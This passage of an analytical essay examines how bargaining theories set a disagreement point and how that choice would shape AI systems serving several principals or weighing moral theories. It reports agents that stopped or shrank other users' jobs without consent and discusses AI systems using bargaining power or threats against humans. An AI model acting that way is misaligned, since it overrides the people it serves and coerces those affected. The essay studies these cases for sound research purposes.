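Seabright proposes that people evolved a genuine tendency to return kindness and punish cheating, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. Such people attract partners if others can recognise them, and he suggests that laughter helps others do so because it is hard to fake. His view is close to Gauthier's, which also relies on people's ability to recognise trustworthiness.

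Seabright expects Binmore and his defender, the philosopher Don Ross, to reply that departures from self-interest are too small and unreliable to support a theory of justice. Binmore asks who, apart from a few saints, gives so much to charity that it really hurts. Seabright answers that small departures can have large effects. For example, a selfish policeman behaves well partly because he may have to face an unselfish judge. *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design* argues that critics such as Seabright overlook the normative requirements Binmore sets for his theory and the different scales on which he models human evolution.

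If Seabright is right, people can trust each other somewhat more than Binmore allows, so more agreements are feasible. Ben might also refuse (12.5, 5.5) out of resentment, even though refusing would leave him with 4.5 fewer goods. Ann would then have to offer him more, although the disagreement point would still be (8, 1).

### Can repeated bargaining wear away an unjust start?

Suppose that Ann and Ben reach their first agreement and later discover a second project worth 18 goods. They start the new bargain from whatever the first one gave them:

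| Weights (Ann : Ben) | After the conquest | After the first agreement | After the second agreement | Ann's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 8, 1 | 14, 4 | 26, 10 | 16 |
| 1 : 1 | 8, 1 | 12.5, 5.5 | 21.5, 14.5 | 7 |
| 1 : 2 | 8, 1 | 11, 7 | 17, 19 | −2 |

With equal weights, Ann's lead never shrinks, but it matters less as both become richer. She has eight times as much as Ben after the conquest and about one and a half times as much after the second agreement. Growth reduces this ratio without returning what she took. The gap widens if the weights favour her and closes only if they favour Ben.

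Binmore predicts that people will consider it fair for a higher-status person to get a smaller share than a lower-status one, but a smaller share of the utility can come with a larger share of the goods. Suppose doubling one's goods is worth the same to Ann and Ben, however many they already have. If Ann starts with 8 goods and Ben with 1, the Nash solution gives her about 13.4 and him about 4.6, because he has so little that he is eager to settle. His gain in utility is about three times hers, yet her lead in goods grows from 7 to nearly 9.

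Bargaining also stops once no change would benefit both sides. Binmore accepts that morality by mutual consent can't move a society away from an efficient equilibrium, since at least one person would lose and so refuse. He admits that this sounds "more than a little Panglossian". This makes a wasteful conquest easier for Ben to reform than an efficient one. If Ann could take most of his product without guards or resistance, and they were already running the joint project, he would have nothing to offer her in exchange for better terms.

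A change in power between one bargain and the next can reverse the conquest. If Ben gains allies and Ann can no longer dominate him, the status quo may move to (6, 6), and the next agreement starts from there. But power can shift in either direction, and Widerquist finds nothing in the theory that favours one over the other. Binmore thinks people may be disposed to return to the equality of their hunter-gatherer ancestors, but he knows that hierarchies have often been stable. If people expect every new contract to start from current holdings, Ann also has a reason to seize what she can before the next negotiation.

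## Could these baselines serve an AI system with several principals?

An AI system sometimes has several principals, or people it works for, such as when it manages a clinic's calendar or spends a computing budget that several researchers share. Developers have mostly built language-model assistants for one main user, and *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models often fail to keep stable priorities when users want conflicting things. A system with several principals needs a rule for weighing their interests, and if that rule is a bargaining solution, it needs a disagreement point.

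A designer could avoid using a baseline by having the system maximise a weighted sum of the principals' utilities. The designer then has to choose the weights, because utility has no natural unit. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) defends a rule that counts each person's worst option as 0 and best option as 1 and adds up the results. But *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) argues that rescaling utilities and adding them up can leave a party worse off than with no compromise. Suppose one plan gives Ann 0.9 and Ben 0, and another gives each of them 0.4. The sum favours the first plan, but Ben would leave if he could get 0.3 by doing so.

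A bargaining solution prevents this, but Peitler and Schlag point out that the Nash solution does not correspond to any social ranking that obeys the usual axioms of expected utility. Suppose Ann and Ben can give a prize to either of them or toss a coin for it, and neither gets anything if they disagree. The prize is worth 1 to each. The Nash solution maximises the product of their expected gains, which is 0 if one of them takes the prize and ¼ if they toss a coin, so it selects the coin toss. A system that maximises expected utility values the coin toss at the average of the two outcomes, so it can never rank the toss above both.

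*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the disagreement point as a fallback for each agent that a designer "must specify and usually leaves implicit". Most proposals to base AI alignment on agreement also leave this fallback implicit.

### What the alignment proposals leave open

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow norms negotiated by the people they affect, with different norms for different kinds of system. They think this is more realistic than a single system that maximises humanity's combined preferences, because no developer has an incentive to build such a system, whereas self-interested parties can all gain from shared norms.

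Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such an agreement may be fair if everyone benefits relative to an "originally fair bargaining position", and they cite Gauthier and Binmore. But the two disagree about that position. After Ann's conquest of Ben, Gauthier would start from (6, 6) and Binmore from (8, 1), and Binmore's reason for choosing (8, 1) is not that it is fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave open what would make the agreement fair, though they lean towards the contractualism of Rawls and Scanlon.

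Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat the ideal agreement as the Nash solution, with gains measured from "a non-cooperative baseline". Working this out is expensive, so they want AI systems to choose among cheaper methods. A system might simulate a negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply a rule that people agreed on earlier. It would pick the method with the highest expected value of

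(product of gains) − (cost of the method).

They do not say what the non-cooperative baseline is, but they require each person to do better than their best outside option, and they exclude agreements that involve deception, manipulation or coercion. This rules out agreements signed at gunpoint, but the outside options may still reflect earlier violence. The omission is more serious when a system uses stored rules, because a rule that came out of a bargain depends on that bargain's baseline, and a system that applies the rule years later has no reason to examine the baseline again.

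More technical work also leaves open which baseline to use. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) concerns AI mediators that propose how to divide the gains in supply contracts or diplomacy. It targets the Nash solution, which exists for any disagreement point that leaves room for gains and so doesn't help a designer choose one. A designer might leave the choice to the model. *MoReBench* (2025) tests whether models can reason within five moral theories, including Gauthier's, using 30 scenarios for each. It found that models favor some theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, possibly because of how developers train them. Training might also influence a model's choice of baseline.

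Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, is more specific, although the parties there are humanity and a population of AI systems. Mohseni distinguishes what each side would have without the other from what it would have if bargaining failed. If conflict would cost humans a fraction δ of the payoff b that they had before AI, their disagreement payoff is

(1 − δ) × b.

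With b = 100 and δ = 0.3, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power could leave humans with 70, unless it had to give them more to keep them productive. The agreement could be peaceful and efficient and still leave humans worse off than before AI. Ben is in the same position when he accepts 5.5 goods after the conquest. Mohseni uses the conflict baseline to predict the agreement and the absence baseline to judge it, but doesn't claim that absence is the right standard of fairness. So a designer need not use the same baseline to predict an agreement and to judge it.

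### One agent for everyone, or one each

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one concrete fallback, which is for people to run their own separate systems if they cannot agree on a shared one. They think little is lost if these systems hardly affect anyone else, but they expect conflict or exploitation if the systems impose large burdens on others.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how groups fare when each user has a separate agent. In 77 scenarios, users' requests competed for something scarce. Researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computation, programmers shared a queue for getting code into a release, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups placed a joint food order or planned a trip. The table compares one agent serving everybody with separate agents that could message each other. Scores are percentages of the best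 possible result, except for the clinic, where they are the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| | Claude Opus 5: one for all | Claude Opus 5: one each | Claude Sonnet 5: one for all | Claude Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
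| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For the food orders and trips, one user in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and a single agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did. Agents that could not message each other did worst with the computing budget, reaching 7% and 2% of the best result.

Much of the damage came from poor coordination. When the number of researchers rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, agents often paid before they had read a message containing the special request. This is unlike Buchanan's anarchy, where people steal knowingly. However, agents built on GPT and Qwen models did interfere with others, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per session. Sessions with such interference usually scored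 higher than sessions of the same scenario without it, so a high total score does not mean every user fared well.

The code queue is the clearest example. Separate agents reached 97% of the best result when a lead agent announced an order of priority and dropped the last request, which left the user who made it with nothing. Without the plan, the agents paid little attention to priority, so that user had a fair chance of getting their code in. A system that respected disagreement payoffs would have to compensate the user or hold a lottery.

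The results also suggest that designers partly determine the disagreement point. Three extra instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents in the clinic from about 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Patients with such agents would have much less to gain from sharing a single agent. A company that sells a shared system could make it look more valuable by supplying poor separate agents.

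### Three rules for a designer

Each of the three theories suggests a rule for setting the disagreement point. Suppose two drug companies, Alder and Birch, hold data on different patients. One AI system that used all the data on behalf of both would earn them 100 million dollars a year in total. If the companies fought, Alder would copy some of Birch's data and hire away its researchers, and they would earn 40 and 10. Without the other company, Alder would earn 30 and Birch 20. At present they earn 60 and 10, under a licence that Birch signed after an earlier raid by Alder. An equal split of the surplus gives these results:

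| Rule | Baseline (Alder, Birch) | Surplus | Division of the 100 (Alder, Birch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict rule, after Buchanan: predict how the principals would fare if they fought | 40, 10 | 50 | 65, 35 |
| Absence rule, after Gauthier: estimate how each would fare without the others | 30, 20 | 50 | 55, 45 |
| Status quo rule, after Binmore: take the present arrangement | 60, 10 | 30 | 75, 25 |

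Alder would reject the absence rule while the licence is in force, because it earns 60 now and would get only 55. A designer with no power to cancel the licence could keep the absence baseline but treat Alder's 60 as a floor, as Binmore does with a right of exit. Alder then gets 60 and Birch gets 40, which is still 15 more than Birch gets under the status quo rule.

Absence can also serve as a floor. Suppose the designer uses the status quo rule and Alder has three times Birch's bargaining power. Alder gets 82.5 and Birch gets 17.5, less than the 20 Birch would earn if Alder did not exist. Mohseni's comparison would reveal this shortfall, and a floor of 20 for Birch would correct it.

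### What the system would have to know

Under the conflict rule, the system has to forecast a fight that the agreement is meant to prevent. The groups in the laboratory experiments varied too widely for such forecasts to be reliable. Making the forecast could also be dangerous, because to estimate how much Alder could take from Birch, the system has to work out how Alder would do it, and Alder could use the answer.

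Absence is easier to measure for short tasks that the system can repeat. Paliskara and colleagues measured it for the computing budget and the code queue by letting one user's agent work with nobody competing for the resource. But the results can't always serve as a baseline. In one scenario, four researchers shared a budget of 100 million tokens, the units in which language models process text, but their jobs needed 288 million in total. Each researcher needed 72 million on average, so a typical researcher working alone could finish all their jobs. The budget can't cover all four, so they can't all start from that position. The designer could use a quarter of the budget each as the baseline, but this assumes that each researcher is entitled to a quarter. Gauthier's theory has the same problem when applied to a crowded island.

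No such trial is possible for Alder and Birch. The system would have to guess what each company would have become if the other had never existed, including which researchers it would have hired and which drugs it would have tried.

The status quo is the easiest baseline to observe, because the AI system can read the licence and the accounts. But people starting a new project have no existing arrangement to consult. Once the system is running, its decisions also become part of the status quo. If it recalculates the baseline every year, each year's division becomes the starting point for the next.

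All three rules give principals a reason to misreport. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, identifies this incentive as the main problem when several parties try to influence how developers train a model. Each million that Birch adds to its reported disagreement payoff raises its share by half a million. Suppose each company overstates by 30 what it could earn alone. The reported baseline is then (60, 50), which adds up to more than 100, so the system would conclude that no agreement is possible even though the companies could gain 50 between them. The system can check a licence fairly easily but would struggle to disprove a claim about what a company might have achieved alone.

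If each company has its own negotiating agent, honesty is not enough to secure agreement. Baumann argues that cooperation can fail even when everyone knows all the payoffs, because the parties have different ideas of fairness. An agent for Alder that uses the status quo rule will demand 75, and an agent for Birch that uses the absence rule will demand 45, for a total of 120. A shared system avoids this deadlock because its designer has chosen one baseline for both companies, so the companies may fight over the choice of designer instead.

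### Preparing for the negotiation

The conflict rule rewards principals for becoming more dangerous. Suppose Alder can spend 2 on ways to disrupt Birch's research, which would lower Birch's conflict payoff from 10 to 2. The rule then gives Alder 69 and Birch 31, so Alder has 67 after the spending, up from 65. Birch can respond by spending 2 to lower Alder's conflict payoff from 40 to 32. The division returns to 65 and 35, which leaves them with 63 and 33 after their spending. Each has wasted 2, but neither would have done better by not preparing while the other did.

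Under the absence rule, Alder gains nothing by threatening Birch, but it can gain by depending on Birch less. Suppose Alder spends 6 to collect data that duplicates Birch's. This raises what Alder could earn alone from 30 to 50 but leaves the joint project worth 100. The rule now gives Alder 65, or 59 after the cost, compared with 55 before. The spending involves no threat, but it leaves the two companies together 6 worse off.

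The status quo rule encourages principals to seize what they can before the system starts. Designers could reduce this incentive by taking the baseline from a date before anybody expected the system. The same method would work against weapons and duplicated data. It would not remove the effects of Alder's earlier raid, because the licence is older than any such date.

Designers also have to decide whether to update the baseline later. In a two-period model, Mohseni shows that humans who expect AI to become more powerful may stop its development to avoid worse terms later, even when both sides could gain from continuing. A binding promise about later shares would solve the problem. Similarly, if Birch expects the joint project to make Alder more powerful and the system recalculates the baseline every year, Birch has a reason to withhold its data. Fixing the shares for several years would help.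 Mohseni adds that a promise negotiated later would reflect the stronger side's added power, so Birch should ask for fixed shares before handing over the data.

### Equilibrium as the fallback

A designer might use equilibrium play as the baseline, as Buchanan does with the natural distribution, in the hope of avoiding both history and imagined absences. Treutlein doubts that equilibrium play is the right disagreement point for evidential cooperation, the idea that people could cooperate with similar decision-makers in parts of the universe they can never reach. If I help promote their goals, this is evidence that those who reason as I do are helping promote mine. These parties never negotiate, so no talks can break down, but they still need some idea of what each would do without the cooperation.

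With three parties, using equilibrium as the baseline can lead to agreements that some of them would reject, though it seems the natural choice because each party then pursues its own goals. In Treutlein's example, X and Y each make 5 for themselves by pursuing their own goals, and each also happens to make 5 for Z. Z makes another 5 alone, so the equilibrium is (5, 5, 15). But X and Y could instead pursue a goal they share, which would give them 8 each and leave Z with 5. All three could also agree on (6, 6, 17), which is better for everyone than the equilibrium, but X and Y would turn this down because they can get 8 each without Z. Any agreement that gives everyone at least their equilibrium payoff leaves both X and Y with less than 8.

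Z's 15 depends on X and Y failing to cooperate, so Z can't count on it once they can. Treutlein therefore suggests a different disagreement point, based on what each party could get if the others formed whatever coalitions they liked but made no threats. In the example this is (5, 5, 5), and the Nash solution from there is (7, 7, 11). But X and Y still do better on their own, so here the change is not enough to keep them in a three-way agreement.

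The principals of an AI system can break away too. If three companies share a system and two of them could set up their own, the third can't rely on what it would earn if everyone worked separately. A designer would have to estimate what every possible group could achieve, and the number of groups doubles with each additional principal.

Treutlein also finds that bargaining from the threat point can leave someone worse off than in equilibrium. In a two-party example, the equilibrium is (3, 3), but the second party has an action that would lower its own payoff by 1 and the first party's by 6. The threat point is then (−3, 2), and the Nash solution from there gives the first party 2.5 and the second 4.75, so the first party does worse than if bargaining had never been an option. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion, and shares Binmore's doubt that people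 can bind themselves to carry out such threats. This doubt is less reassuring for AI systems, because a developer could build a negotiating agent that would carry out its threats.

### Principals who contribute nothing

Suppose the system has a third principal, a patients' group called Cedar. It has no data, earns nothing and cannot harm the companies, so its disagreement payoff is 0 under all three rules. If the system starts from the absence baseline and splits the surplus of 50 equally among the three, Alder gets about 46.7, Birch 36.7 and Cedar 16.7. The Nash solution gives every party a gain whenever some outcome lets all of them gain, because the product of the gains is 0 when anyone gains nothing.

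Cedar gets this share only because the designer counted it as a party. The companies could earn the same 100 without Cedar, and Gauthier lets nobody claim part of a surplus they did not help produce. Levine and colleagues include everyone whom a decision affects, which would include Cedar. That seems right for a system that affects patients, but it is a moral decision about who counts, and the companies' self-interest doesn't support it.

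The developer of the AI system presents the opposite problem. If the developer replaces Cedar as the third party and would also earn nothing alone, an equal split again gives it 16.7. The rule thus treats a company that built the system the same as a group that contributed nothing to it. To distinguish the two, a designer has to ask what Alder and Birch could earn without each of them. Alder and Birch would still earn 100 without Cedar but only 70 without the developer, under the present licence.

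Even this answer depends on whether someone else could do the developer's job. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy something it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI needs the product. By the same reasoning, a developer with close competitors could claim much less than 30. Users who supply training data are in an even weaker position. If the absence rule considers them one at a time, each has almost no claim, because removing one user out of a million would hardly change the system. Removing all of them, however, might leave the developer with nothing to train it on. Mohseni notes that suppliers who control an input jointly keep their bargaining power, which gives users a reason to negotiate as a group.

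### People outside the agreement

All three rules divide the gains among the principals, but none limits what the principals may do to anyone else. Suppose Alder and Birch could earn 10 more by doing 40 worth of damage to outsiders. Under any of the rules, each company would gain 5, so both would agree to do the damage.

A designer could add Gauthier's proviso as a separate limit on what the system may do. But the proviso only forbids gaining from people at their expense, so it protects outsiders in some cases and not in others:

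- If the companies sell records stolen from hospitals, they gain from the hospitals and leave them worse off, so the proviso forbids it.
- If they raise the price of a drug that only they can make, the hospitals that still buy it are better off than if the companies did not exist, so the proviso allows it.
- If they dump waste near people with whom they have no dealings, the proviso allows this too, as it does for Gauthier's upstream polluter.

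It would not protect Z in Treutlein's example either. When X and Y begin to cooperate, Z's payoff falls from 15 to 5, but Z would also have had 5 if X and Y had never existed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want AI assistants to promote their users' interests only in ways that avoid harming or endangering others, and they want everyone with a stake in a system to help negotiate its norms. This approach would exclude the stolen records and probably the waste. Whether it would exclude the higher price depends on how the norms define harm. If the hospitals help negotiate those norms, they become parties to the bargain, and the designer has to decide what they would have without an agreement.

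## Could they serve to combine values within one system?

An AI system that works for only one person may still have to combine several values. Suppose it advises a donor who cares about human poverty and animal suffering but isn't sure how much animals matter. Philosophers call the donor's problem moral uncertainty, and some treat the competing moral theories as parties to a bargain. Such a bargain also needs a disagreement point, but a moral theory cannot actually leave a negotiation.

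The usual approach, which involves no bargaining, multiplies each theory's score for an option by the donor's credence, or degree of belief, in that theory, and adds up the results. This requires a common scale for all the theories, and a theory on which the stakes are enormous can determine the result even if the donor hardly believes it. *Accounting for Context* (2026) adds that, when credences vary with context, this method can favor an option that is worse according to every theory.

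### Moral theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the weighted Nash solution instead. If the agent has credences p₁ and p₂ in two theories that give an option scores of u₁ and u₂, the rule picks the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂.

Credence here serves as bargaining power. The theories need no common scale, since units don't affect the Nash solution. The Nash solution also favours compromise. Suppose the disagreement point d is (0, 0), two options score (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third scores (0.7, 0.7). The Nash solution then picks the third for any credence between 30% and 70%.

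Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement. They therefore look for a disagreement point that makes the bargaining rule give acceptable advice. One candidate assigns each theory the score of the available option it ranks worst. Another is a lottery that selects a theory with probability equal to the credence in it and then follows that theory. A third is doing nothing.

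These can lead to very different advice. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill two people unless the agent pushes a man in front of it, which would kill him. The agent has 90% credence in a theory that favours pushing him and 10% in one that forbids it.

| Disagreement point | What the Nash rule selects |
|---|---|
| Each theory's worst option | Push with a probability of 90% |
| Lottery by credence | Push with a probability of 90% |
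| Doing nothing | Never push |

If doing nothing is the baseline, any chance of pushing the man leaves the second theory worse off than no agreement would. That theory therefore has a veto, even if the agent's credence in it is only 1%.

Using each theory's worst option creates a different problem. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker is unsure whether only humans count morally or all sentient animals do. The two theories score four applications as follows:

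| Application | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the credences are equal. Without the rat experiment, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and the disease project wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45. With the experiment, the worst scores are −50 and 0, and the cash transfers win by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585. Adding an application that nobody would fund has changed which project gets the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest preventing this by ignoring options that are worse than some alternative according to every theory.

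The baseline can even make a theory the agent hardly believes decisive. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, and the theories favour different options, each by 1 unit. If the unlikely theory's disagreement payoff equals the value of its worse option, but the likely theory's is more than 99 units below the value of its own worse option, the rule selects the unlikely theory's favourite. The likely theory's bargaining position is very weak because disagreement is so much worse than either option on that theory.

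The other main difficulty Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise is that the advice depends on how the agent divides up decisions. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She finds two theories equally plausible, one of which puts most weight on the money and the other on the killing. If she decides both questions together, she can follow each theory on the question it weights most, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both theories. If she decides them separately, the rule is to toss a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 on both. A system that handles one request at a time would miss the better outcome.

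### Giving each theory a budget

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the usual approach. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, report that the published version of the paper changed this verdict to a draw, and they defend bargaining with a different baseline. They imagine each theory owning a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. If the theories can't agree, each spends its share as it thinks best.

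In their main example, Jane is equally torn between a theory that wants more happy people to exist and one that considers it wrong to create people. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the theories score the result as

10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

If half the money goes to each theory's favourite cause, the effects cancel out and both scores are 0. Giving all the money to malaria nets makes both scores 3, so it is the Nash solution.

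In this baseline, the parties have property before they bargain, as in Gauthier's theory, but they use it to frustrate each other, as in Buchanan's anarchy. The basis for ownership comes from neither author, since a theory gets its share because Jane finds it plausible and not because it produced something, as Ben did by growing his harvest. Kaczmarek and colleagues want to explain why people who are torn between two causes often split their donations in proportion to their credences, but their baseline already assumes a proportional split.

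A choice that can't be divided is harder to share out. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory a lottery ticket and letting the theories agree in advance on what the winner will do. In a trolley case where the agent has 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing, this means a 10% chance of killing the man. One of the three finds that plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive", so they also offer a version that takes the most probable action.

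### Is the disagreement point a minor assumption?

In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Moore, Choi and Levine tested whether people prefer the Nash product to a simple sum. They asked American participants to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one scenario, a proposal saves one group $1 per medical visit and the other two $101 each, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 to 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

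Some participants saw a chart in which the largest area marked the largest sum, some saw one in which the largest volume marked the largest product, and others saw both or neither. The table gives the results for scenarios in which every saving was 1, 51 or 101.

| Chart | Rules disagree: chose larger product | Rules disagree: chose larger sum | Rules agree: chose the option both favour |
|---|---|---|---|
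| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |

Guessing would give 33%. People preferred the larger product even when the chart displayed the sum. The results without charts are weaker evidence, because participants without charts often missed the option that was best under both rules. People also preferred the product to a rule based only on the worst-off group, and to sums with a penalty for inequality wherever the two rules disagreed.

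Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the Nash product requires a disagreement point but don't consider this a significant assumption. They argue that anyone who can score every proposal can also score "a sort of null action". This is reasonable for their health department, which could adopt none of the proposals and leave costs as they are.

But the null action affects which proposal wins. Suppose that without an agreement every group would pay $40 more per visit than now. The gains from the unequal proposal are then 41, 141 and 141, and those from the equal one are 91 each. The unequal proposal has the larger product, 815,121 to 753,571, so the Nash rule selects the same proposal as the sum. The further the common baseline falls, the more closely the Nash rule resembles the sum. The participants' preference for equal savings therefore supports the Nash product only with a baseline near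 zero. The participants were not asked which baseline they considered right.

Small changes in the baseline can also matter. Moore and colleagues give it as 1 in one note and 0 in another. If one proposal saves the three groups $1, $101 and $101 and another saves them $2, $50 and $50, the first ranks higher with a baseline of 0, but the second ranks higher with a baseline of 1 because the first then gives one group no gain.

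The assumption is harder to defend when the parties are values. Moore and colleagues also applied both rules to a dataset that lists the values bearing on everyday dilemmas, and the rules disagreed in about 1.5% of 98,694 cases. In one, Owen considers sending flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name. Sending them has a lower sum than not sending them, but a higher product. Moore and colleagues score each value's support for an option from 1 to 2 and multiply the scores, so even an option that a value fully opposes counts as a gain for that value. If they had measured gains from 1, each option would have left some value with no gain, and every product would have been 0. Using inaction as the starting point doesn't settle whether to measure from 0 or from 1, because not sending the flowers is already one of Owen's options.

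### What would it mean for a value to be absent?

Gauthier's absence test depends on how each party would fare without the other. If a person disappears, their labour goes with them, but a value has no labour, body or property to take away. Its absence could mean that the resources that would have been used to promote it go unspent, or that they are used to promote the remaining values instead.

Suppose a system spends 12 million dollars for a foundation that values health and wildlife, and the foundation gives health three quarters of the weight. Each million produces 1 unit of health or 1 unit of wildlife protection. A wetland project would use the whole budget and produce 30 units, which the system can divide between the two in any proportion. If it splits the surplus equally, the two readings give these results:

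| If one value were absent | Baseline (health, wildlife) | Surplus | Division of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its share of the money would go unspent | 9, 3 | 18 | 18, 12 |
| The other value would direct all the money | 12, 12 | 6 | 15, 15 |

Giving each value the whole budget seems closer to Gauthier's test, since a foundation that had never cared about wildlife would still have 12 million dollars. But this removes the foundation's priorities from the baseline and often makes the baseline impossible to reach. The two values would start from a total of 24 units, but without the wetland project the budget produces only 12.

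Leaving the share unspent keeps the baseline within the budget here, but only by assuming that part of the money belongs to each value. Even with that assumption, the approach fails when values work against each other. Each of Jane's theories would score 5 if half her money were spent as it recommends and the other half left unspent, and 10 if all of it were spent that way, but they can't both score more than 3.

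### Conflict and the status quo inside a model

Buchanan's and Binmore's baselines are easier to apply, and versions of them already appear in methods for training one model on several objectives. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) describes an optimiser that first has the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium. It uses each objective's loss, or error, at that point as its disagreement level, then looks for settings that maximise the product of the improvements on those levels. This is close to Buchanan's procedure, but he starts from conflict because people who do well in it need a reason to leave, and that reason doesn't apply to training objectives, which don't choose whether to accept an agreement.

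*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) sets out a method that solves a new bargaining problem at every training step. It weights each objective by roughly one divided by its gain from that step, which favours objectives that would otherwise gain little. The fallback is the current model, so the method applies Binmore's baseline thousands of times, updating it at each step. It does not make up for earlier training that neglected an objective, just as an equal split of later gains never closes Ann's lead over Ben.

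### Can one value coerce another?

A party can make threats only if it has a choice about doing harm. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post, distinguishes an opponent who cannot help doing harm from one who has other options. It may make sense to make concessions to the first to limit the damage, but that is no reason to make them to the second. Jane's two theories are like the first opponent. The one that opposes creating people favours contraception on its own moral grounds, and would do so even if the other theory didn't exist. The theories frustrate each other, but not as a way to get better terms.

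Developers can, however, build systems whose parts behave strategically. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) trains a separate voter for each moral theory. Under one voting scheme, the system acts entirely on the theory with slightly more credence and ignores a compromise that would partly satisfy both theories. If such voters could also influence the disagreement point, training might teach them to make threats.

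Gauthier's reasons for excluding force mostly don't apply here. He expects Ben to stop paying once Ann has disarmed, and concludes that rational people should insist on narrow compliance. A moral theory can't break an agreement in this way, because the agent carries out the whole decision. Giving utilitarianism too little weight doesn't wrong it, either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes bargaining as optimising several objectives from a reference point, and on that view a designer may use whichever reference point works best. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose theirs in much the same way.

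Treutlein is less sure that coercion stops mattering when nobody actually negotiates. Threats might matter in evidential cooperation for the same reason that bargaining does, even though the lack of explicit threats suggests that coercion should be irrelevant. The same doubt applies to moral theories, because someone who thinks that imaginary bargaining shows how to compromise needs a reason to leave out imaginary threats.

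There is a good reason to leave them out, though it isn't Gauthier's. A theory's influence should depend on how likely it is to be right and on what is at stake, and its capacity to obstruct other theories is evidence of neither. The theory that counts animals preferred the disease project, and the rat experiment moved money away from that project without giving anyone a reason to think that animals matter less. This argument excludes accidental leverage as well as leverage from threats, so it is broader than a ban on force, but it does not determine where the baseline should be.

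Combining values can still be indirectly unfair to people, because values often concern particular people. One of the values in Owen's dilemma is the girlfriend's right not to be deceived. If a badly chosen baseline gives that value too little influence, the girlfriend loses out. Compliance matters again if a developer builds the system from separate agents that can withhold work or information from each other, because those agents could break an agreement and the system would need a way to make them keep it.
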